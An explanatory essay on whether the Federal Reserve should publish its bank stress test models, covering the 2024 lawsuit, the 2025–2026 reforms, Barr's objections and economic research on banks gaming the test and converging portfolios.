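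In December 2017, when the Fed proposed the wider disclosure that it adopted in 2019, it gave two reasons for not publishing its models in full. First, a bank that knew the full models could change its business to improve its stress test result without reducing its risk, and if many banks did so, their holdings would become more alike. Second, banks might build internal models that resembled the Fed's and so miss risks specific to their own business.

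A bank can end up with the same bad loans by gaming the Fed's model or by copying it. Suppose the model for office loans ignores how much of a building is empty. A bank that games the test buys loans on half-empty buildings because those loans pay more interest and the bank knows the model understates their risk. A bank that has copied the model buys the same loans without noticing the risk, because its staff no longer look at vacancies. The first bank probably has internal estimates of the risk that a supervisor could find, but the second has none.

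Withholding the models didn't stop all gaming. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, describes how some banks bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have had to keep renewing them, and their price would have risen sharply as a real recession approached.

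Supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges. Barr uses them to argue that full disclosure would make gaming easier, which seems right. But the banks could think of the hedges without knowing the models' equations, as long as they knew the Fed would again test them against a deep recession. The example therefore supports varying the scenarios at least as strongly as it supports keeping the models secret.

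### How a supervisory exercise became a binding rule

The first test, in 2009, was an emergency measure to restore confidence in 19 large financial institutions. Regulators told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine raised their share from private investors. From 2011 the Fed ran an annual review and could stop a bank from paying dividends if its projected capital was too low or its planning was poor. Banks complained that the Fed's assessment of their planning was subjective and that the whole process was unpredictable.

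The Fed responded in 2020 with the stress capital buffer. It stopped objecting to banks' capital plans on grounds of poor planning and began using a fixed formula to turn each bank's test result into a capital requirement. Banks had wanted something more predictable, and the change also gave them a new legal argument. American law generally requires an agency to publish a draft of a binding rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Banks could now argue that the models and scenarios, which the Fed had never put out for comment, were effectively part of a binding rule because the test results determined capital requirements.

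Their practical complaint was that the requirement swung in ways nobody outside the Fed could fully explain. Goldman Sachs's buffer rose from 5.5% to 6.4% after the 2024 test, then fell to 3.4% a year later. For a bank with about $700 billion of risk-weighted assets, that 3-point drop is about $21 billion of capital. A milder scenario and changes in Goldman's business may account for much of the fall, but an outsider without the models couldn't work out how much.

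Secrecy also made errors harder to find. Goldman appealed its 2024 result and persuaded the Fed to lower the buffer to 6.2%, a difference of roughly $1.4 billion. The Fed cites the appeal as an example of useful feedback on its revenue model. But a bank could appeal only its own result, and it saw only part of the calculation. Academics and investors had even less information.

Barr replied that banks were far from uninformed, and that the Fed phased in material model changes over two years with a full explanation. Barr thought the banks were asking for something close to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". The comparison fits the scenario better than the models. A student who knows how an exam is marked still has to answer the questions, while a bank that knows the models can look for risky assets for which they project low losses. But the banks couldn't see the models when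 they disputed a result, whereas a student who disputes a mark can usually see the marking scheme.

### The lawsuit of December 2024

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios and reduce the volatility of the resulting requirements. Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* (2025) quotes a statement that the Board made this commitment "in an effort to avoid litigation". The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, two bank trade groups, sued anyway the next day, together with several business groups.

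The suit challenged the Fed's use of undisclosed models and scenarios to set binding requirements. The banks got most of what they wanted through new rules. In April 2025 the Fed proposed to average each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed the wider changes to disclosure. By then it had also made commitments to the court, according to a Bank Policy Institute statement quoted in Banking Dive.

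The lawsuit only partly explains the change. Large banks had long wanted fuller disclosure, and Hintze (2026) notes that they had allies inside the Fed, including Randal Quarles, who led its bank supervision from 2017 to 2021. Barr calls the Fed's response a policy choice. The Fed could have defended the suit to the end or stopped using the test to set requirements, which Barr preferred.

### The proposal of October 2025

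The Fed's board voted 6–1 on 24 October 2025 to seek comment on the new approach (GRIP, *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*, 2025). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) divides the package into two proposals, one on the models and the disclosure process and the other on the 2026 scenarios.

The Fed posted the models in full on its website at the same time. For each one, it listed the equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and known limitations, and explained its choices and the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed to publish this documentation every year, to invite comment on the annual scenario and on any material change to a model, and to answer substantive comments before making such a change.

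The Fed did not write the models into law, although it asked the public whether it should. Doing so would have resembled what the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. Under the approach the Fed proposed, it can still make small changes without a comment period, so the public's chance to comment on a change depends on whether the Fed counts it as material.

The Fed expected several benefits from publishing its models. Outsiders could help improve them, and investors could judge banks better. Banks could plan their capital with more confidence, which might make them more willing to lend. People would also have less reason to suspect that supervisors had adjusted a model to get the result they wanted. A supervisor with secret models can tighten them when a risk appears, but it can also relax them under political pressure, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

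The Fed also listed drawbacks, which were largely the reasons it had once given for secrecy. The first was "reduced dynamism". Material changes to the models would take more time and staff, so the Fed might keep to simple and familiar methods and be slow to test new risks. The second was overreliance on a single framework. Banks might neglect their own models or make them more like the Fed's. They might also move into business whose risks the Fed's models underestimated, which would leave the banking system more vulnerable to those risks. The Fed concluded that the benefits justified these drawbacks, but it didn't quantify either.

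The Federal Reserve tried to limit gaming by changing the test's dates. It proposed to test balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December, so that it could publish the scenario for comment after banks' balance sheets were fixed. For the market shock, it proposed to choose a date from a full year instead of a five-month window. A bank that wanted to look safe on the unknown date would then have to look safe for all twelve months, which would bring it closer to being safe. However, the earlier balance sheet date means that the test would use data three months older.

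The scenarios involve the same trade-off. The Fed proposed numerical guides for more of the variables, including foreign GDP. In the 2007–09 crisis, GDP fell about 6% below its expected path in Britain and the euro area and about 10% below in Japan. The Fed chose a single figure of 7.5% for all three, because a lasting difference between them could have encouraged banks to lend more in one region than another. A predictable scenario can thus steer lending even when every number in it is reasonable. Compared with what happened in 2007–09, however, the single figure is too mild for Japan and too harsh for Britain and the euro area. The Fed kept the freedom to choose a figure between 5% and 10% for each region in any year.

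### Barr's objections and the replies

Six governors, including Michelle Bowman, Christopher Waller and Stephen Miran, voted for the proposal, and only Barr voted against it. Barr (2025) made ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Many overlap with the drawbacks the Fed itself listed, so the disagreement is mainly about how large those drawbacks are and whether the safeguards are enough.

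Barr expected banks to game the test by buying assets whose risk the models underestimated and by taking on temporary hedges beforehand. If many banks chose the same assets, risk would become concentrated across the system. The new dates partly address temporary hedges, because a bank would have to maintain them for longer. They don't stop a bank from moving permanently into an asset whose risk is underestimated. To address that, the Fed would have to notice the shift and correct the model, and the correction might have to go through public comment.

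Barr also feared that the models would "ossify", or become too rigid to keep up with changes in banking, and pointed to the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent. The comparison is only partly fair, because that test used coefficients that its regulator never re-estimated, while the Fed plans to publish updated documentation every year. But the Fed's staff would have to publish models and scenarios and respond to comments before each annual test, and Barr doubted that they had the resources to do this on time.

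The comments themselves might push capital requirements down. Suppose a set of models contains ten errors that cancel out, five that raise banks' requirements by $2 billion each and five that lower them by the same amount. Banks have reason to report only the first five. If the Fed corrects everything they report, requirements fall by $10 billion, even though each correction was justified. Barr calls this a "one-way ratchet". Academics and other outsiders could report the remaining errors, and the Fed's case for disclosure partly depends on their doing so, but they have less money at stake than the banks and less data about the loans.

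More predictable tests could also lead banks to hold less capital, even if the requirements don't change. Banks hold more than they have to, partly because they don't know what their requirement will be after the next test. Suppose a bank's requirement is 10% and it holds 12% in case the requirement rises. If the requirement becomes easier to forecast, the bank may decide that 11% is enough. On $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would then have $2 billion less to absorb losses. The Fed counts better capital planning as a benefit because the bank can use its capital to make loans, while Barr counts the smaller cushion as a drawback.

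Barr worried about model monoculture, in which banks would invest less in their own risk management and concentrate on passing the Fed's test. The Fed had conceded that this might happen, but thought banks might also improve their models by comparing them with the Fed's and finding something they had missed. It is hard to tell from outside whether a bank has corrected a real error or simply adopted the Fed's assumption, because either change brings its model closer to the Fed's.

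Barr's most concrete objection was to the model changes that the Fed proposed alongside disclosure. The revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion in projected capital across the banks. The mortgage model, for example, would no longer reflect regional differences in losses, and projected losses from operational failures would no longer depend on the state of the economy. The effect on capital requirements would be smaller for banks already at the 2.5% floor.

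The Fed expected its new revenue model to offset most of this effect. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new model relied on banks' own estimates of their fee income and expenses, and banks would learn to make those estimates more optimistic. The Fed later published the 2025 results under both the old and the proposed models, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025). That comparison can show whether the changes offset each other for one year's balance sheets, but not how banks would respond once they knew the models.

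Barr's last major point was that publication is irreversible. If comments showed that disclosure was a mistake, the Fed could not restore secrecy until it had replaced the models. Barr thought the Fed should have asked whether to publish before it published. This is a strong objection to the order in which the Fed acted, because it could still have published the models later. Waiting for comments would only have delayed disclosure, although the lawsuit made delay less attractive.

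Supporters mostly defended publication on grounds of fairness and accuracy. InvestmentNews' *Fed supervisory shift toward transparency could steady markets and credit outlook* quotes Bowman's view that the test could stay rigorous while becoming more transparent and less volatile. The two bank trade groups argued that public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital prudently. Neither argument directly addresses the possibility that banks could behave worse once they know exactly how the model works, even if it is more accurate.

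Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the aim of making requirements steadier from year to year. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said of the averaging proposal. That is a good description of a stress test used to find out about risk. But uncertainty is a drawback when the test also sets a capital requirement, because a bank can't plan for a requirement that changes for reasons it doesn't understand.

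### Barr's alternative

Barr wanted the Fed to keep running the test every year and publishing each bank's results, but to stop using those results to set the buffer automatically. He thought this would remove the legal reason to publish the models for public comment. The Fed could then change the models quickly, test several kinds of crisis, and keep the details confidential.

Ordinary regulation would set the buffers instead. Barr suggested that the current 2.5% floor was probably right for most banks outside the most systemically important group. Banks in that group with large trading operations would need larger buffers, perhaps through a requirement tied to their trading-book risks. If the test regularly showed that the fixed buffers were too low, the Fed could raise them through public rulemaking.

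A fixed buffer has the disadvantage of responding less to differences between banks. Suppose one bank's capital ratio falls by two percentage points in the test and another's falls by four, and neither plans to pay dividends. Their buffers are 2.5% and 4% under the current formula, but both might be 2.5% under Barr's plan, even though the second bank is more vulnerable. Barr would let the Fed require such a bank to hold extra capital by special order, but only in exceptional circumstances.

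Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute criticized the plan as poor policy that was inconsistent with the law and the Fed's commitments. The plan would address the banks' complaint that the Fed set binding requirements without public comment, but it would keep a secret test that could still influence how supervisors treated them. A bank given a special order based partly on that test might find the order as unexplained as its earlier buffer.

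The plan seems better at limiting gaming than either full secrecy or full disclosure. A bank gains less from inflating its test result if the result doesn't set its capital requirement. But it would instead gain from gaming the fixed rules, which are public and, like risk weights, miss some risks.

### Frozen buffers and the 2026 test

On 4 February 2026 the Fed finalised the scenarios for that year's stress test and voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments (FindKnowDo, *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*). The public could still comment on the models because the Fed had extended the deadline by a month, to 21 February. The Fed said it would base the 2026 test on the methodology it had published in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

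Barr dissented again, treating the freeze as early evidence that public comment was making the test stagnate, since buffers would no longer reflect banks' latest risks (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). Barr also said the Fed had changed the models in several ways that made the test less severe, without making other changes that would have kept it realistic.

The freeze doesn't settle the argument about ossification, because it was a one-time pause while the Fed changed systems. It also probably didn't lower capital requirements overall. Every bank passed the mild June test, despite hypothetical losses that *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (Daly, 2026) puts at $708 billion. If the Fed had used those results, it would more likely have cut the average buffer than raised it. Individual banks could still have become riskier without any change in their buffers.

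### The final rule of September 2026

The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026, again by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It issued two final rules, one on annual public comment and scenario design and the other on averaging. Both largely followed the 2025 proposals, and the first also changed the testing calendar.

Campbell (2026) reported earlier that month, in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, that two new provisions had come from the public comments.

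For banks with large trading books, the Fed counts the worse of two market shocks, which makes it harder to game the test by preparing for one particular crisis. Suppose a bank would lose $10 billion if interest rates jumped and $4 billion if they fell. If the Fed tested only a fall, it would record a $4 billion loss. If it tested both and took the average, one of the options it raised in 2025, it would record $7 billion. Under the final rule it records $10 billion, so a bank gains little from a hedge that works only against the milder shock. The second shock doesn't help with risks that both shocks leave out.

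The Fed will start averaging results over two years only in 2028, so that the average includes only results from models that have been through public comment. It expects the reforms to roughly halve year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall amount of capital.

Simple arithmetic gives about the same reduction. When the Fed moves from one two-year average to the next, the buffer changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If results vary randomly around a steady level, that change is typically half as large as the change from one year's result to the next. Averaging has this effect whether or not the models have improved, so steadier buffers will not be evidence that public comment has made the test more accurate.

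Averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's projected fall in capital goes from three percentage points to five and stays there, its buffer rises to only 4% in the first year, leaving aside dividends. On $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank has $2 billion less capital that year than it would need based on the latest test alone. After a fall in risk, the bank has more capital than it would need on that basis.

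On the same day, the Fed opened a 60-day comment period on a model of banks' noninterest income that would better reflect the different ways banks earn it. That income is part of the revenue projection that the Fed had expected to offset its milder loss models in 2025. Barr's doubt about the offset remains unresolved, because the Fed may still change one of the models that the offset depends on.

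Barr warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the test and, with it, banks' ability to withstand a crisis. Bowman said they would preserve the test's strength and give the public more assurance that capital requirements reflected banks' risks. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, thought the exercise had become too hollow to be used to set capital requirements. Like Barr, Appel would use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

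### How Europe and Britain divide the work

European regulators rely more on the banks' own models. In the European Union's stress test, which the European Banking Authority coordinates every two years, banks run a common scenario through their own models. The Authority prescribes much of the method, including a fixed balance sheet and limits on some projections. Supervisors then compare the banks' results with their own estimates and can make a bank revise a figure that looks too optimistic. For some kinds of income, where banks' projections had been hard to compare, the Authority has moved the calculation to supervisors.

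The results are tied less closely to capital than in the United States. Supervisors use them to set "guidance", an amount of capital they expect a bank to hold above its binding requirement. They can allow for a weakness in the test when they set this amount, much as Barr would like the Fed to do.

The Bank of England also begins with the banks' own projections, but it adjusts them with its own models and judgement before it publishes the results. Since 2025 it has planned a full test of bank capital every other year, according to CMS's *BoE*. In other years, it may run a smaller exercise itself, which is less work for the banks. It also runs exploratory exercises on risks that have little to do with the economic cycle. Its regulators use the main test to help set a separate buffer for each bank.

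Under these systems, a mistake in one bank's model doesn't automatically carry over to other banks' results. A bank can also explain most of its own result, because it made the first calculation. But it has the same reason to choose optimistic assumptions that banks had when they used internal models for capital requirements. Supervisors have to correct those assumptions, and the more often they replace a bank's figure with their own, the closer the European and British tests come to the American one.

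## What secrecy buys and what it costs

The Fed argued first for keeping its models secret and then for publishing them, without measuring how banks would respond to either policy. Economists have tried to work out those responses using theory and data from the years when the models were secret. In theory, secrecy makes it harder for banks to exploit the regulator's mistakes, but it can also discourage useful lending. In practice, banks could learn a good deal about the test from its published results, and their portfolios became more alike while the models were still secret.

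### A bank that knows more than its regulator

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, built what they believe is the first formal model of this choice. In it, one bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and it knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. Its regulator has only a noisy estimate of that value, which represents the output of the regulator's stress test model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but the regulator wants the bank to buy it only if it would be worth enough in a crisis.

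They disagree because the bank doesn't bear the full cost of a crisis. In one example, the safe asset always pays $1, while the risky one pays $2 in normal times and less than $1 in a crisis. Suppose a crisis has a 20% chance, and a bank left with less than $1 does $3.50 of damage to everyone else. If the risky asset pays 80 cents in a crisis, it pays $1.76 on average, so the bank gains 76 cents by choosing it. The expected damage is 70 cents, so society gains 6 cents. If the asset pays only 20 cents in a crisis, the bank still gains 64 cents, but society loses 6 cents.

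The regulator first announces a pass mark and says whether it will reveal its estimate. The bank then learns the risky asset's value in a crisis. The regulator obtains its estimate of that value and either reveals it or keeps it secret. The bank chooses an asset, and the regulator runs the test. The safe asset always passes, and the risky one passes if the estimate reaches the pass mark. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and bear some further cost, such as a fall in its share price.

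If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank follows it and ignores its own information, even though it knows more than the regulator. It buys the risky asset after a passing estimate even when it knows the estimate is far too high, and avoids the asset after a failing one even when it knows the asset is sound.

Under secrecy, the bank has to weigh the gain from passing against the cost of failing. Suppose a loan earns the bank 1 if it passes and costs the bank 3 if it fails. At a 40% chance of failing, the bank expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it doesn't lend. At a 20% chance, it expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it does. It breaks even at a 25% chance of failing.

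Sound loans are more likely than weak ones to pass the regulator's test, so the fear of failing discourages weak loans first. But it can discourage sound loans too. A bank may have no doubts about a loan and still face a 40% chance of failing the test, because it doesn't know how the regulator's model will treat the loan.

### Why an easier test can repair the damage

Suppose 200 banks are each considering one loan, with the same gain of 1 and cost of 3 as before. Half of the loans are good and would each benefit society by 1, while the other half are bad and would each cost society 2. The regulator's model sorts the loans into four grades, but not very accurately.

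| Grade from the regulator's model | Good loans | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 60 |

Publishing the grades is better under a hard test, which only A and B pass. If the regulator keeps the grades secret, even a good loan has a 40% chance of failing the test, so no bank lends and society gains nothing. If the regulator publishes them, banks make the 60 good loans and the 20 bad ones that they know will pass, and society gains 60 − 40 = 20.

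Now suppose the regulator also passes loans graded C. Under secrecy, banks go ahead with good loans because only 20% fail the test, but they don't make bad loans because 60% would fail. Of the 100 good loans, 80 pass, and society gains 80. If the regulator published the grades under this easier test, banks would also make the 40 bad loans that pass, which would cancel the gain.

| Society's gain | Hard test (A and B pass) | Easier test (A, B and C pass) |
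|---|---|---|
| Grades published | 20 | 0 |
| Grades secret | 0 | 80 |

Leitner and Williams proved that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, the best secret test is always better than the best published one. Secrecy can make banks too cautious, but the regulator can correct this by lowering the pass mark, as long as bad loans don't become worth the risk.

Under the easier secret test, the regulator fails 20 loans even though only banks with good loans have lent. Once the loans are made, it would do better to pass them all, but if banks expected this, they would make the bad loans too. A regulator that can't commit to failing such loans has less power over banks, though Leitner and Williams found that secrecy is still better than publication even then.

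This result helps the Fed less than it seems to, because the Fed can't set a separate pass mark for each bank. Every bank in the test faces the same minimum capital ratio of 4.5%, but some banks fear a bad result more than others. Suppose half of the 200 banks don't mind failing the test and the other half refuse to take any chance of it. Under secrecy, the first half apply for every loan, and the same loans get through as if the regulator had published the grades. The second half never lend, so under the hard test society gains 10 instead of the 20 it would gain from publication. Leitner and Williams showed that when banks differ enough, publication can be better even if the regulator chooses the best common pass mark.

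The model also fits the Fed's older test better than the present one. A bank could fail the older test outright, but now a slightly worse result means at most a slightly larger buffer. A bank may still avoid a loan if it can't predict how the Fed will treat it, but nobody has a good estimate of how much lending this prevents. Leitner and Williams cite a study finding that uncertainty about a rule on "qualified mortgages" led banks to cut their mortgage lending. The study supports the banks' complaint only indirectly, because it concerns a different rule.

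Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw the stress tests as a Fed governor until 2017, thought the Fed would have to raise minimum capital requirements materially if it published its models. Leitner and Williams consider this only partly right. In the example above, the best published test is harder than the best secret one. But when banks hardly mind failing, a secret test has to be very hard to restrain them, and the best published test may be easier than the best secret one.

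### When the regulator should reveal part of its estimate

A regulator can also disclose only some information. Suppose failing the test costs each of the 200 banks 0.6 instead of 3. A bank will then lend if its chance of passing is at least 37.5%. Under the easier test, a bad loan has a 40% chance of passing, so every bank lends and society gains nothing. The hard test keeps the bad loans out but fails 40 of the good ones, so society gains 60.

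The regulator can do better if it keeps the easier test and tells a bank when its loan has an A. A bank that hears nothing then knows that its loan has a B, C or D. If the loan is bad, its chance of passing is 35 out of 95, or about 37%, so the bank does not make it. Banks with good loans still lend, and 80 of those loans pass. The five banks whose bad loans have an A also lend, because they know that those loans will pass, and society loses 10 as a result. The net gain is 70.

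Leitner and Williams (2023), in the *Journal of Finance*, conclude that some disclosure may be best when banks have a high appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly. The 2020 version of the paper also describes an odder policy that sometimes works even better, though a public agency would have trouble defending it. The regulator gives good news about some loans with very low grades as well as those with the highest, so a bank that hears good news can't be sure it will pass.

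In 2019, the Fed began a different kind of partial disclosure by publishing loss rates for hypothetical portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn that banks might avoid more unusual loans and crowd into loans like those in the portfolios, because they can predict how the test will treat those. If so, even limited disclosure could make banks more alike. Leitner and Williams only sketch this argument, since their main model has one bank and can't represent herding.

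They also consider the worry that banks would stop building their own models if the regulator published its estimates. A bank will pay to find out what an asset would be worth in a crisis only if the regulator keeps its own estimate secret. But a bank facing a secret test may find it cheaper to study the test than the asset. It would then spend money guessing the regulator's estimate and learn nothing about its own risk, and publication would at least save that money. Secrecy therefore encourages useful research only if measuring the risk is a reasonably cheap way to predict the test result.

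### Publishing results can make banks alike

The Fed kept its models secret but published each bank's results. In *Stress tests and model monoculture*, Rhee and Dogra (2024) asked whether regulators should publish results at all, given that a test inevitably classifies some healthy banks as risky.

*Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, an early draft by Dogra and Rhee (2017), describes how this could make banks more alike. Each bank chooses between two sound projects. One pays off in one state of the economy and the other in the opposite state, so the economy is safer with some of each. The regulator can recognise the first kind as sound, but with its model it can't tell the second kind from a worthless project. After the banks have chosen, some bad banks with worthless projects appear. All the banks then have to raise money from investors, who can't tell the good banks from the bad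 ones without the regulator's help.

Suppose 70 sound banks have the first project, 30 have the second, and there are 20 bad banks. If the regulator publishes nothing, investors know only that 20 of the 120 banks, or 17%, are bad. If it publishes its results, the 70 banks that pass can borrow cheaply. Of the 50 that fail, 40% are bad, so investors charge them all much more or refuse to lend. The other 30 are sound and fail only because of a gap in the regulator's model. Banks that expect this will choose the first project instead, and the economy will no longer be protected if that project fails.

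Once banks have chosen their projects, publishing the test results never does harm and often helps, because investors waste less money on bad banks. The damage comes earlier, when banks choose a project with the test in mind. A regulator might therefore want to promise in advance that it will sometimes withhold the results, but it would have to keep that promise just when publishing looked most attractive.

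Rhee and Dogra found that the regulator should publish the test results only when investors' difficulty in telling good banks from bad ones is either very severe or very mild. When there are many bad banks, investors may refuse to fund even sound ones, so publishing is worthwhile despite its side effects. This resembles 2009, when the first American stress test helped to restore confidence. When there are very few bad banks, a bank that fails the test is probably a sound one with the unusual project. With only one bad bank in the example, 30 of the 31 that fail are sound. Investors value their project because it is scarce, so publication rewards the banks that chose it.

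Dogra and Rhee conclude that if failing banks have to sell assets, which pushes down prices for other banks, diversity matters more and the regulator should publish even less often. They also conclude that a test that lets some bad banks pass can be better than a more precise one, because fewer of the banks that fail the test are then bad, and a sound but unusual bank suffers less from being among them.

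Rhee and Dogra's reason for secrecy has little to do with gaming. Leitner and Williams assumed that banks want more risk than is good for society, so the regulator hides its estimate to stop them exploiting its mistakes. In Rhee and Dogra's theory, the sound banks act in their shareholders' interest, which is also society's, and investors' reaction to the results pushes them towards the same project. Hiding the equations would help little, because banks could learn from the published results which kinds of business pass. The Fed couldn't follow the advice to withhold results, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires it to publish a summary.

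### What banks could learn from old results

A secret model hides less when banks can predict its output. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala's *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015) compared the losses that the Fed projected for the same banks in its 2013 and 2014 tests, and found that they were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could therefore closely estimate its result from the previous year's.

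Some of this predictability is harmless. A bank's loans change gradually, so a good model should give similar results from one year to the next. Predicting the result for an existing portfolio is also easier than predicting how that result would change if the bank made different loans.

Banks had some evidence about that too, because the Fed published loss rates by type of loan for every bank in the test. Banks could make the same rough guesses from these as from the loss rates for hypothetical portfolios. A bank could also compare the Fed's loss rate for its credit cards with its own estimate to see whether the Fed was too lenient about credit cards in general, but it couldn't tell which cards the Fed was most lenient about. The published equations and coefficients show these differences far more precisely, so this detail is probably the main thing that secrecy still protected.

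The Risk.net article *DFAST monoculture is its own test* describes an analysis of Dodd-Frank Act stress test (DFAST) results from 2015 to 2017. It warns that highly predictable results could encourage banks to arrange their balance sheets for the test and neglect risks that are harder to detect. Nobody can repeat that analysis for recent years, because since 2020 the Fed has tested banks under only one hypothetical recession, and most banks now take part only every second year. The evidence on predictability therefore comes mostly from the test's early years.

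### Whether banks copied the Fed's projections

In those years the banks also published stress test projections from their own models, so economists could check whether their projections moved towards the Fed's. Angela Deng, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner of the New York Fed did this in *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), where BHC means bank holding company. They looked at projected loan losses, pre-tax income, and revenue before loan losses in the tests from 2013 to 2015, the last of which covered 31 companies.

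They first asked whether a bank's projection was closer to its own projection from the year before or to the Fed's. The regression was

bank's projection this year = a × bank's projection last year + b × Fed's projection last year,

plus an adjustment for each year. A bank that copied the Fed would give a large b. For all three measures, a was positive and statistically significant, while b was much smaller and not significant.

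They then asked whether banks closed the gap between their own projections and the Fed's. Suppose a bank projects loan losses of 4% and the Fed projects 6%. If the bank is copying the Fed, its next projection should rise. But when the Fed had projected higher loan losses than a bank, the bank lowered its own projection the following year almost half the time. After allowing for changes in the Fed's projections, the researchers found no significant tendency to close the gap for loan losses or pre-tax income. They found one for revenue, but the gap explained little of the change in banks' revenue projections.

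Even the revenue result may not be a sign of copying. If a bank's projection is unusually low one year by chance, it will probably be higher the next, which brings it closer to the Fed's even if nobody at the bank has looked at the Fed's figure. The study could also have missed copying, because it covers only two year-to-year changes for each bank, and a bank can adopt the Fed's methods without matching its numbers. The results for loan losses are modest evidence that banks kept to their own models at first, but they don't cover the period after 2020, when the test result began to set the buffer. According to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, the later reforms also made most banks less responsible for producing their own projections.

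### Tested banks' portfolios became more alike

The evidence of growing similarity is stronger for banks' assets than for their risk models. *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2019) used balance sheets and confidential data on individual business and commercial property loans to follow 19 banks that had been in the annual stress test since 2012.

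To compare two banks, Bräuning and Fillat squared the difference between the banks' portfolio shares in each category, averaged the squares and took the square root. Suppose one bank has 50% of its assets in household loans, 30% in business loans and 20% in securities, and another has 20%, 30% and 50%. The distance between them is √((0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3), or about 0.24. If the first bank moves to 40%, 30% and 30%, and the second to 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance falls to about 0.08. Bräuning and Fillat then converted these distances into a similarity score, which is 1 for the closest pair of banks and 0 for the pair furthest apart.

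Average similarity among the tested banks rose by more than 5% after 2011, while similarity among large banks outside the test hardly changed. For business loans, similarity by credit rating and by region rose by almost 10%. Similarity by industry rose less, and similarity by loan length showed no trend. Property loans became more alike by region, by loan size relative to the property's value, and by the property's income relative to its value.

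The Fed's public description of its model for business loans said that the probability of default depended on the borrower's industry and on the bank's own rating of the borrower. Banks thus knew that both mattered, but they didn't know the coefficients. Their loans became considerably more alike by rating, which fits the idea that banks adjusted to what they knew of the test. The smaller change by industry fits it less well.

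Banks with the worst results changed their portfolios most. The tenth of banks whose capital fell most in each test then moved their overall portfolios towards those of banks that had done well, especially the best performers. For business loans, Bräuning and Fillat compared each bank with itself over time and removed trends common to all banks. They found that only banks that had done badly overall and had large projected losses on business loans changed their lending in this way. They found no such response for commercial property loans, possibly because those are a small part of most banks' portfolios and expensive to rearrange.

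Individual banks became more diversified while the 19 taken together became more concentrated. An example with two equally large banks shows how this can happen. Suppose one has 80% of its loans in the West and 20% in the South, and the other has 80% in the Northeast and 20% in the South. The first then moves to 30% in the West, 55% in the South and 15% in the Northeast, and the second to 30% in the Northeast, 55% in the South and 15% in the West. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares. For each bank this figure falls from 0.68 to about 0.42, but for the two combined it rises from 0.36 to 0.40, because the South's share has risen from 20% to 55%. The pattern among the 19 banks looks like a real case of what Wagner's model described, in which banks that diversify end up with similar portfolios.

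The test may not be the only reason banks became more similar. Banks with bad results began with unusual portfolios, so they had more room to become like the others. The shares of large financial institutions had also been moving more closely together since long before the tests, starting in the 1990s, when American banks gained the right to open branches across state lines. Large banks faced other new rules during the years of the tests, too. A 2014 rule required them to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a month of withdrawals, which gave them all a reason to buy the same assets. Many banks outside the test were also outside these rules, so they are an imperfect comparison.

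A later paper, Bräuning and Fillat's *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (2025), addresses part of this problem. It found that banks cut the supply of loans that cause larger losses in the test, especially if they had lost a lot of capital in earlier tests. This held even among assets that count equally towards ordinary capital requirements, so differences in risk weights can't explain it. It also found that the banks' contributions to systemic risk increased.

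Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, reached a similar conclusion using banks' exposure to risk instead of their portfolio shares. Tested banks became increasingly similar after the annual tests began, while untested banks, other financial firms and non-financial companies did not. Two research teams using different measures have found the same contrast between tested and untested banks, so the tests probably contributed to the growing similarity.

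It is harder to say whether the convergence was harmful. A stress test is supposed to make banks cut back on loans that would do badly in a crisis, and if the Fed judged those loans correctly, the banks became safer. The danger is that a crisis unlike the Fed's scenario could hit the loans they all moved towards. Bräuning and Fillat say that greater concentration does not by itself make the system riskier. Their similarity score also has no natural unit, so a 5% rise can't be turned into an estimate of losses.

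### Better figures without lower risk

Convergence changes what banks own, but some banks seem to have improved their figures in other ways. In *An Examination of Bank Behavior Around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2020), Marcia Cornett and colleagues compared tested and untested American banks. They found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than untested banks in the quarter whose balance sheet the Fed used for the test, and the increase then reversed. A bank could do this by postponing share buybacks for a few months.

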